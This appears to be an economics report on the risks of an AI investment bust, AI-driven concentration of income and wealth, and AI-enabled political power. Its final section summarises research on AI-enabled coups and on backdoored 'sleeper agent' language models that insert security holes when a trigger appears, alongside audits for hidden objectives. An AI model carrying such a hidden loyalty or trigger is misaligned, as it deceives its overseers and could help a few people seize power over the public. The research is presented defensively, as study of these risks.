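*Progress and peril* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, cites estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) attributes only about 0.3 points to a pickup in technology spending over the first three quarters, but the two figures cover different spending and different months. Imports also complicate these estimates. A server built in Taiwan raises American investment and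 imports by the same amount, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. A bust would therefore reduce American GDP by less than the headline spending suggests, and foreign manufacturers would bear much of the rest of the loss.

Companies might well cut back suddenly. The BIS describes the building boom as a contest in which each company spends heavily because it believes a few winners will take most of the market. A company that spends mainly for fear of its rivals has much less reason to continue once they stop. In the BIS's model of such a contest, the extra spending reduces the sector's total gains and can exceed them if AI disappoints. Shortages add to the risk, since companies sign long contracts for chips and electricity to secure supplies.

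Cancelled projects would hurt engineering and construction contractors early, and the BIS notes that their balance sheets are comparatively weak. The IMF expects other businesses to also cut spending on adopting AI. Electricians and engineers would need time to find other work, and a half-built data centre in a remote county has few other uses.

### Poorer shareholders

When shares fall, their owners cut back on holidays, cars and kitchens. The size of the effect depends on how much less people spend for each dollar they lose. With a $10 trillion fall in share values and a response of three cents a year per dollar,

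$10 trillion × 0.03 = $300 billion of lost spending a year,

or about 1% of American GDP.

Three cents is a reasonable figure. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compared how local jobs and pay responded to stock market moves in American counties where people own many shares and in counties where they own few. It estimated that households change their spending by 3.2 cents a year for each dollar of stock wealth gained or lost, which would make the loss $320 billion. The data predate the AI boom. Households may respond less this time if they haven't yet started spending their recent gains, or more if they have come to rely on those gains for retirement.

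Some of the loss would fall outside America. If foreigners owned a fifth of the shares, $60 billion of the $300 billion would come out of spending elsewhere. But when households spend less, restaurant owners and builders earn less, and they cut back too. If these later rounds added half as much again, the total would be $450 billion.

A crash could also be much bigger than $10 trillion. In a 2025 essay for The Economist, *Gita Gopinath on the crash that could torch $35trn of wealth*, the economist, until recently the IMF's second-in-command, estimated that a repeat of the dot-com crash would wipe out over $20 trillion of American households' wealth. She estimated that this would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two points, before counting any fall in investment. The simple calculation gives a similar result for consumption. At three cents per dollar,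 a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or around 3% of consumption.

A given percentage fall in share prices does more harm than it used to, because people hold more of their wealth in shares. The BIS calculates that the value of shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010. American companies make up about 64% of a leading index of world shares, so savers almost everywhere own some. In *IMF答一财*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 葛 (2026) reports the IMF's finding that share prices in developed Asian markets move most closely with AI stocks, while those in Britain and the euro area move less closely with them. But investors in the less sensitive markets may still be exposed, because they bought many more shares in the American AI giants between 2022 and 2026. A London pension fund could take large losses on its American shares even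 if the London market held up reasonably well.

### Losses on debt

Central banks worry more about the growth of AI borrowing than about high share prices, because a shareholder who loses money can wait, while a borrower who misses a payment defaults. The lender may then have trouble paying its own debts.

The largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years, according to *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that these companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England's November Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one place more likely to spread.

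Among the debts that finance AI, the bonds of the largest companies are probably the safest. Riskier debts are owed by companies that rent out AI chips, builders of data centres, and borrowers from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. According to the BIS, these funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. The loans are larger than those to other industries but have similar interest rates and repayment periods, so lenders may not be charging enough for the risk. Some AI companies already have to pay higher interest relative to safe bonds, although shareholders still expect large gains.

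Many data centres belong to outside developers, who lease them to a cloud company on long contracts. The BIS points out that these contracts often contain exit clauses, so a lender may expect twenty years of rent from one of the richest companies in the world when the tenant can leave much sooner. The terms are rarely public, and the BIS sees a risk that borrowers have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

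Losses could then reach businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Some private credit funds open to ordinary investors already face withdrawal requests and have sold assets to meet them. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) adds that direct-lending funds have promised companies credit on demand. In a crisis, many companies would draw on it at once, just when the funds were short of cash. The funds would then stop making new loans, so losses on data centres could leave a profitable furniture maker unable to renew its credit.

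### Circular financing

Some of the debt comes from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker buys a $10 billion stake in an AI developer. The developer borrows another $20 billion and promises to buy $45 billion of chips over five years. The chip maker reports the promised orders, and its expected revenue and share price rise. None of this is improper, and car makers have long lent money to their customers. The chips are real, and the developer may use all of them profitably.

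Now suppose the developer earns less than it hoped and cancels $20 billion of orders. The chip maker loses those sales, as any supplier would, but it also loses $6 billion on its stake in the developer, which is now worth perhaps $4 billion. The lenders, who relied on the developer's growth, get back only $12 billion of their $20 billion.

Vamvakidis and Wu, who work on financial stability at the IMF, reviewed 14 circular AI deals made since 2023. They found that the deals had supplied roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of loans and other debt, and that the companies receiving this money had in return promised future revenue of $1.4 trillion. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) quotes Wu warning of a "triple whammy".

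The commitments exceed the financing by $450 billion. Even if the AI companies passed every dollar they received back to their suppliers, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors, plus money for wages and interest. At an assumed rate of 7%, interest on $650 billion is about $46 billion a year, nearly OpenAI's annualised revenue. The obligations are spread across many companies and many years, so the gap doesn't mean they are about to default, but the deals do depend on AI revenue continuing to grow quickly.

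The total is still growing. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* reported that the IMF estimated circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt.

### Lost chip exports

South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Sales to the AI industry explain much of the boom, which has hidden weak consumer spending across Asia. Countries in the AI supply chain have also coped better with the energy crisis than countries outside it.

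Exporters of AI chips and equipment depend on very few buyers. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for these imports. If a handful of American companies halved their orders, no other customer could replace the lost orders. A phone maker can't use a chip designed for training AI, and the factories that make the most advanced chips cost tens of billions of dollars even when idle.

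Poorer countries that sell no chips would also suffer. The IMF expects credit to tighten there, because nervous investors tend to pull money out of risky places generally.

### What the IMF's scenarios assume

The IMF's January update refers to a scenario in which a "moderate correction" in AI shares and tighter credit reduce world output in 2026 by 0.4% from what it would otherwise be. The IMF offered this as a reference point and called the true effect highly uncertain. Its economists warned in an accompanying blog post, *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), of far-reaching consequences if technology investment fell more sharply.

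The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, went further by setting out three AI scenarios. Deniz Igan, who heads work on the world economy in the IMF's research department, discussed them with Yicai in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026). The table compares each scenario with the IMF's main forecast.

| Scenario | What the IMF assumed | Effect on world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five | 0.6% higher by 2029 |
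| Supply bottlenecks | Asian manufacturers can't meet demand, hardware prices jump and the productivity gains arrive late | 0.2% higher by 2029 |
| Market correction | Productivity gains fail to arrive as expected, American shares fall by 20% and credit tightens markedly | 1.1% lower by 2028 |

In the market correction, the United States loses 1.8% of GDP and Asia 1.7%. The bottleneck scenario adds 0.4 percentage points to US inflation by 2028, leading the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by about 0.7 percentage points.

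Press reports disagree about the worst case. 凤凰网, relaying The Wall Street Journal, wrote that a crash would cut world growth in 2028 by as much as 1.3 percentage points. The article *IMF答一财* says the same outlook includes a scenario in which GDP falls by up to 0.4 points, investment by up to 1.3 and consumption by up to 0.6. Someone may have mistaken the investment figure for the growth figure, or the reports may describe different analyses. Igan's figure of 1.1% deserves the most weight because she was explaining her own department's work, and the Thai news site posttoday gave the same number in November 2026.

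The 1.1% is a shortfall in the level of GDP, not a fall in annual growth. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027. If it would otherwise grow by 3.4% again in 2028, a 1.1% shortfall by the end of that year would lower average growth over the two years to about 2.8%. For the United States, the same calculation with 2.3% growth and a 1.8% shortfall gives about 1.4% a year. Unemployment would rise and a short recession would be possible, but the downturn would be much milder than the one in 2008.

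The scenario may be too mild, though, because a 20% fall is small for the end of a bubble. American shares lost about half their value after 2000. The BIS notes that world shares fell by 19% when the United States raised tariffs in 2025, with little effect on the economy because prices soon recovered. The damage from the IMF's market correction presumably comes from shares staying down and credit tightening. If shares fell by 50% and lenders failed, the economic losses would probably grow more than in proportion to the fall in shares. The IMF says the scenarios are not forecasts and does not rank them by likelihood.

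### Why some busts become banking crises

The BIS compares AI with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real technical advance, attracted more money than the business could repay and ended in a recession. These cases make a recession after an AI bust quite plausible, but they are a selection of famous busts, and the harm they did varied enormously.

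Britain's railway bust of the 1840s is a reason to take AI's $1.4 trillion of revenue commitments seriously, because much of the harm came from investors' promises to pay later. In 1845, investors could buy railway shares with a small deposit and a promise to pay the rest on request. The companies requested much of it in 1846 and 1847, when construction was at its height. Britain was also importing large amounts of food after bad harvests, which drained gold from the Bank of England. Investors sold other assets to pay, credit became scarce, and a financial panic followed in October 1847. The panic eased soon after the government allowed the Bank to exceed its legal limit on banknotes. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850.

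The dot-com crash destroyed a great deal of wealth but did surprisingly little damage to the wider economy. American output fell by less than 1% in the 2001 recession. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, compared the dot-com and housing busts in a 2012 speech, *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*. He said the fall in dot-com shares wiped out more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, at least as much as the housing bust, without major financial instability. He attributed the 2008 crisis to weaknesses in the financial system that turned a loss into a panic, rather than to the size of the initial loss.

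In 2008 the losses fell on institutions that had borrowed almost everything they invested. A bank that owns $100 of assets and owes $96 is bankrupt after a 4% loss. Many also relied on loans they had to renew every few days, so a rumour about bad mortgages was enough to cut off their funding. They sold assets to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and put other banks in trouble. American output dropped by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

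Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged Bubbles*, studied 17 countries over about 140 years and found that bubbles fuelled by credit led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries than other bubbles. Housing bubbles fuelled by credit did the most damage.

Heavy borrowing doesn't guarantee a banking crisis, because lenders' ability to withstand losses matters at least as much as the amount of debt. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily around 2000, and WorldCom's collapse in 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy until then. The bondholders lost a lot of money but could mostly absorb it, because pension funds and insurers don't face runs the way banks do.

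AI's lenders are somewhere between those of 2000 and those of 2008 in how fragile they are. Bondholders and private credit funds hold much of the risk, and they are generally less fragile than the banks of 2008. But banks lend to the private credit funds and insurers invest in them. The BIS describes the banks' exposure as growing and opaque. In the IMF's latest stress test, the global banking system as a whole remains resilient, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below regulatory capital thresholds, up from 18% a year earlier.

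*Brace for Impact*, by the Open Markets Institute and the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, concentrates on such weaknesses. It explains how they could turn an AI crash into the next financial crisis and proposes steps to keep ordinary people from bearing the costs. Both groups want tighter control of big companies and finance, so one would expect them to stress the danger. Still, they are right to distinguish a crash from a crisis, and the IMF makes a similar recommendation, calling for limits on banks' exposure to AI and private credit.

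### What might soften the blow

Optimists point first to the wealth of the companies involved. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said in October that the largest cloud companies had entered the boom with plenty of cash. Microsoft is indeed in a much stronger financial position than WorldCom, the telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002. The cloud companies borrow to keep building, but they could stop building and repay their bonds from the profits of their older businesses.

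The financial strength of the biggest companies protects their bondholders and makes a banking crisis less likely, but it does little for investment or exports. A rich company can cancel an order as easily as a poor one, and a chip maker in Korea or a contractor in Texas then loses a sale. There was a small example of the wider damage in October, when worries about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers pushed down semiconductor shares and the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power. Two Australian data centre companies postponed their stock market listings.

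A bust can leave something useful behind. Britain kept its railways, and the fibre-optic cable that bankrupted telecoms companies around 2000 later carried cheap internet traffic. An AI bust would leave less of lasting value, because so much of the money goes on chips. With the split that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a training campus, $1 trillion buys about $667 billion of computing equipment and $333 billion of buildings and power supply. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, with both losing value steadily. After five years, when a railway would still have most of its life ahead of it, the equipment would be worthless and the buildings and power supply would be worth $250 billion, a quarter of the original $1 trillion.

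New power lines and substations would still be useful after a bust, and published research would remain available. But these benefits go to future users, often after someone has bought the assets cheaply from a bankrupt owner. They don't repay the original lenders or restore the jobs lost in the meantime.

The IMF doubts that central banks could now soften a bust as the Federal Reserve did in 2001, when it cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year and helped keep the recession short. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026, and the major central banks have begun raising rates. Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the IMF department that monitors financial markets, said that governments clearly had little room to spend more, and that central banks would concentrate on inflation unless a shock to the economy pushed prices down.

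An AI bust might be such a shock. It would reduce demand for electricity, building work and chips, all of which have been in short supply, and cautious households would spend less, which would hold down other prices. Vamvakidis's exception could therefore turn out to be the usual case. But oil prices might keep inflation high even as demand fell, and central banks would then hesitate for months to cut interest rates. A central bank can still make emergency loans to solvent banks during a panic while it keeps rates high, much as the Bank of England did in 1847. Those loans would stop a run on the banks, but they wouldn't revive demand for chips.

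## How ownership of AI could concentrate income and wealth

The economic half of the argument for concentrated control has three steps: AI replaces workers, income shifts from wages to capital (machines, software and buildings), and most of that income goes to the small minority who own most of the capital.

Any of these steps could fail to happen even if the others do. AI could make workers more productive instead of replacing them. It could replace many of them without raising capital's share of income, if machines became so plentiful that each one brought its owner very little. Or capital's share could rise to 70% in a country where everyone owned a similar amount of capital, and inequality would hardly change.

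### What more capital does to wages

The split of income between capital and labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and employers respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is about 0.5.

When there are more machines per worker, each machine earns less relative to a worker. If σ is constant and markets are competitive, the earnings of one machine relative to one worker change with (K/L) raised to −1/σ, where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Multiplying by the number of machines per worker, K/L, gives total capital income relative to total labour income:

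capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here c is a constant that depends on technology. Suppose capital initially receives 40% of income and labor 60%, and capital per worker then rises 16-fold.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, (σ − 1)/σ | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change in the ratio | Divided by 16 | Multiplied by 4 |
| Capital's new share of income | 4% | 73% |
| Total output | 1.6 times as high | 4.8 times as high |
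| Average wage | 2.6 times as high | 2.2 times as high |

Two economists can therefore agree on how many machines are coming and still expect opposite results. Most estimates of σ are below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found σ below 1 very consistently for the United States. Trammell and Patel accept this as a description of the past, when tools such as hammers were useless without people to use them, but they expect AI and robots to push σ above 1. The disagreement is mostly about whether old estimates apply to machines that can operate, repair and build other machines, which more data on older tools can't settle.

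Average wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. The average wage more than doubles in both columns, although labour's share falls to 27% in one of them. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the American labour share dropped from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and further automation would still raise average wages, though some workers would lose out. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that wages rise while the labour share falls, but in that model the wage falls if AI becomes a perfect substitute for labour.

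### If machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens to wages as automation nears completion. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that keeps rising. The tasks complement one another, so output depends heavily on the scarcest ones.

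Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the work that only people can do more valuable, and pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Wages rise at first and later fall. For a fixed stock of capital, K, and a labour supply, L, labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L). With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is 10/11, or about 91%. In one example, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. If this is right, a long history of automation raising wages is poor evidence that it will continue to raise them.

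More capital postpones the fall, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. If it shrinks by 12%, wages grow by 12% while output grows by 18%. Above 18%, automation outruns investment, and wages fall to what an equivalent machine earns and stay there. They simulate four cases:

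| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Grow by about 2% a year, with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

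Korinek and Suh answer the usual objection, that technology has always created new jobs, by arguing that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks, so a machine that can do all the old tasks can do the new jobs too. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before chatbots existed. The argument holds only if machines can take over every task, and people may insist on human judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing.

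In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Trammell disputes how far wages would fall. He argues that Korinek and Suh's calculation holds one parameter of the economy fixed while machines become perfect substitutes for people, and that holding a different one fixed could give almost any wage. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. Trammell also points out that adding robots is like adding people, and a larger population doesn't lower wages if the stock of equipment grows with it.

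In Trammell's analysis, wages fall if robots and people compete for something that nobody can make more of, such as land. They can also fall if investors switch from buying tools for people to buying robots. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources can hold wages down. When they add one that earns 10% of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. The claim that "AGI would make labour worthless" is therefore much too strong, because whether wages collapse depends on details nobody knows.

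Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, goes further and proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He argues that workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) But the pre-AGI economy in his proof uses no compute, so the only scarce input workers need to recreate it is their own skill. Real workers would also need land and machines, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

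Restrepo still expects labour's share of income to approach zero, because nobody would pay a person more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, while total compute keeps growing. That could take a long time. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, perform about 10²¹. Even at the low figure for the brain, compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. Labour's share might also level off well above zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers could keep a fixed share of income forever if machines could never do one essential physical task.

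### The missing office jobs

A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that this was mostly because employers didn't hire, rather than because they laid people off, and that the study points to AI as a possible cause.

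The contrast with other jobs makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. AI is also unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have deepened it later. An earlier Burning Glass analysis covered finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which employ about a fifth of American workers. In Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these sectors peaks in November 2022 and is 1.9% lower by early 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that November.

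These sectors kept producing more with fewer people. Automation could explain this, but so could companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then not replacing everyone who left. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists that correction and general streamlining as possible causes alongside automation. Higher interest rates could also have hurt technology and finance more than hospitals or restaurants.

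Measuring a job shortfall against a past trend also assumes that the trend would have continued without AI. In slides from March, Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, notes that the American working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration policy has had a major effect. Job growth at the pace of the 2010s would be hard to repeat with or without AI. Weak hiring isn't clear evidence of AI's effect either, because companies also leave vacancies unfilled when they are unsure what they will need next year. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Jobs & Hiring Trends Report* (2026) describes record uncertainty about economic policy in 2025, with tariffs and monetary policy both unsettled.

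Comparing similar employers that adopted AI at different times would provide better evidence. It could show whether hiring fell first for the tasks that AI took over, which national totals can't show. Levanon thinks AI is starting to eliminate office jobs, and he may well be right, given how much of this work AI can now do.

### Competition between AI companies

If income does move from workers to capital, it will go to particular companies. The AI supply chain has four layers, and some are more open to competition than others.

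| Layer | What favours a few firms | What favours many |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Enormously expensive factories, and software written for one maker's chips | Large customers can design their own chips |
| Data centres | Access to cheap credit and scarce grid connections | Many landlords can buy the same equipment |
| Models | A training cost that doesn't depend on the number of users | Open-weight models, and methods that rivals soon copy |
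| Applications | Existing customers, private data and habit | Low start-up costs and a choice of models to build on |

Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which limits what Nvidia can charge, but they still need another company to manufacture them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in data centres, where smaller companies such as CoreWeave compete with them for customers.

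A company with more customers can spread the cost of training a model more widely. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $100 a year to run for each customer. To cover its costs in one year, a company with 100 million customers has to earn $150 from each, while a company with 10 million has to earn $600. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF's workshop expected such economies of scale to keep new competitors out. They also warned that complicated regulation could help the biggest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

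Open-weight models are probably the best check on the companies that sell models. Someone who downloads one has no training bill, so in the example they could offer it for a little over $100 a year. The leading company can then charge extra only for what its model does better. A law firm might pay a lot for that difference, but a shop that just wants its emails sorted will not. This check lasts only as long as someone keeps paying to train models and giving them away. A company might do that to sell something else or to hurt a rival, and it can stop when that reason disappears.

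Cheap models also do little to spread income if a few companies own the machines that run them. A user who switches to an open-weight model stops paying the model's developer but still pays for chips and electricity. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once there is enough of it, though they say this could take a long time.

Competition between AI companies should limit monopoly profits and would make AI cheap for its users, but it might not stop wages from falling. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though every market is competitive. People who had lost their jobs to AI could use it cheaply, but competition wouldn't give them an income.

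### Inherited capital

American households' shares are in few hands. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of public shares in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

If all capital income followed this pattern, the top tenth's capital income would equal 37% of national income when capital's share was 40%, and 65% when it was 70%. These figures overstate the change somewhat, because ordinary families own houses. But modest houses are of little use to robot factories, and Trammell and Patel expect them to gain much less from automation than company shares. Many of the most promising AI companies are private, so small investors can't buy their shares directly. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

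Trammell and Patel worry most about the effects over generations. At present, when rich families accumulate capital, they lower its return and raise wages, which reduces inequality again. Full automation would remove this effect. The rich also tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better advice and enter deals closed to everyone else. Even a small advantage compounds, so if one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 7%, the ratio between them roughly quadruples in 50 years.

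New fortunes now come largely from starting companies, and most young people build up savings from their wages. If AI systems started the companies and did the work, people could do neither, and their wealth would depend on how much their parents passed on to them. Some heirs would still squander their fortunes, though trusts can prevent this. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start, or at least to those of their heirs who saved most and invested best.

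Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the most thorough reply. (The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inherited wealth tends to grow more unequal.) Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share but not that the share must approach 100%. That would require either that people have no advantage over machines at anything, even a relative one, or that capital accumulate forever. Investors keep accumulating capital only while another machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better equipment comes out, and savers want a 3% return, each additional machine must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Any lasting shortage of land or energy could bring the return below that. Capital's share would then settle at perhaps 60% to 80%.

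This is a strong objection to the claim of "nearly everything", but it does little to answer the broader worry about concentration. A capital share of 70% would be far above anything in the historical record that Trammell and Patel cite, and if capital ownership stayed as it is now, income would be extremely unequal.

### Taxes and public ownership

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because owners could otherwise build their robot factories elsewhere. Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers for as long as wages mattered. If savers insist on the same return after tax, they will fund fewer machines, which lowers wages.

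The σ = 2 economy from the earlier example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, after capital per worker has risen 16-fold, the government takes 10% of capital income and savers insist on the same return after tax as they earned before it. In the long run, the capital stock falls by half and wages fall by 21%. The tax revenue equals only 15% of the old wage bill, so workers lose even if the government gives them all the revenue.

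This argument depends mostly on the extreme assumption that savers accept no reduction at all in their returns. Owners can't unbuild a data centre to avoid a new tax, and some rich people would surely go on saving at a lower return because they have no other use for the money. But Albrecht is right that a heavy tax on capital is a much riskier remedy while most people still live on wages.

Some taxes do less damage. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Taxing monopoly profits, rather than ordinary returns on machines, needn't discourage investment much. This is a reason to care about competition between AI companies, even if competition can't protect wages. Land can't move abroad or shrink when a government taxes it, but natural resources earn only around 5% of the world's income,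 so taxing them could not pay for everything. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't weaken the incentive to save, but it also wouldn't stop wealth from becoming more concentrated.

Governments may have to change their taxes in any case. Barhoumi and colleagues expect AI to reduce revenue from wage taxes just as more people need support.

Another approach is to spread ownership of the capital itself. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Suppose a public fund owned 20% of all shares and paid every citizen the same dividend. The poorer half of American households would get half of the fund's income, which is 10% of all dividends, plus 0.8% from owning 1% of the remaining shares. Their share of all dividends would rise from 1% to 10.8%. The government would need money to buy the shares or the power to take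 them, and later governments would have to leave the fund alone.

### Owning shares without control

Wider share ownership would spread the profits from AI, but it might not spread control. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 is an example. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Anyone could buy in at around $83 a share. But the filing created five classes of common stock, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that only one was for sale.

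According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the structure in Anthropic's October filing gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. However, a separate trust elects most of the directors. Holding 50.1% of the votes also doesn't entitle the co-founders to 50.1% of the profits.

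Two of Anthropic's suppliers have bought shares in the company, Google about $10 billion worth and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, so Broadcom can earn money from Anthropic as a seller, a lender and a shareholder without controlling it.

One reasonable argument for this arrangement is that founders and a trust that can't be outvoted may find it easier to put safety or long-term research ahead of short-term earnings. But it also means that a pension fund, or a public fund set up to share the gains from AI, could own a large part of Anthropic and still have very little influence over who may use its models and for what.

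## How control of AI could become political power

Whoever controls the most capable AI could gain political power as well as profits, because it could do the work of officials, police officers and soldiers. Rulers have always needed people for that work, and people can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops allied with the politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin, and the elected German government fled. But workers across the country went on strike, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and he gave up after four days.

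The political half of the argument for the concentrated-control scenario is that AI could remove this check. A strike would be little threat to a ruler whose machines collect taxes, run power stations and guard the streets.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to follow orders, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. In the extreme case where they always agree, a 1% chance of refusal means a 99% chance that all of them obey. Real soldiers take their cue from one another, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so the first figure greatly exaggerates the protection that people provide. But a plotter with human followers has to win over many people, while a plotter with AI only has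 to get the training of one model right.

The need for willing helpers has never been a reliable check on dictators. Many have found enough of them by paying their soldiers well and frightening everyone else. AI would reduce the number they need. It would probably weaken the check that officials provide before the one that soldiers provide, since language models already do a lot of office work and robots are much further from replacing an infantry unit.

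### Seizing power with few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy once AI is more capable than people at most things. A president or general could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to him, sell them to the army and wait until the models controlled enough of it to seize power. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to a system far better than any person at hacking, weapons design and planning, and use it to build power until nobody could stop them.

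Researchers have produced something like secret loyalty on a small scale. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Auditors can sometimes detect hidden aims. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found it, and the team that could only query the model did not. Inserting a security hole on cue is far simpler than staging a coup, but these results are a good reason to give auditors full access to a model and its training data.

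Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against using AI to seize power, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies' models run an army's logistics, a secret loyalty in one company's models could disrupt the army but probably wouldn't be enough for someone to take command of it.

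Rules and supervision are the weaker measures on this list, because a president who plans a coup may control the agencies that supervise. Sharing access and using several suppliers seem more reliable, since they leave other people with the means to resist. Both depend on rivals having AI of similar quality, as several companies do now. A six-month lead would matter much more if AI progress became much faster.

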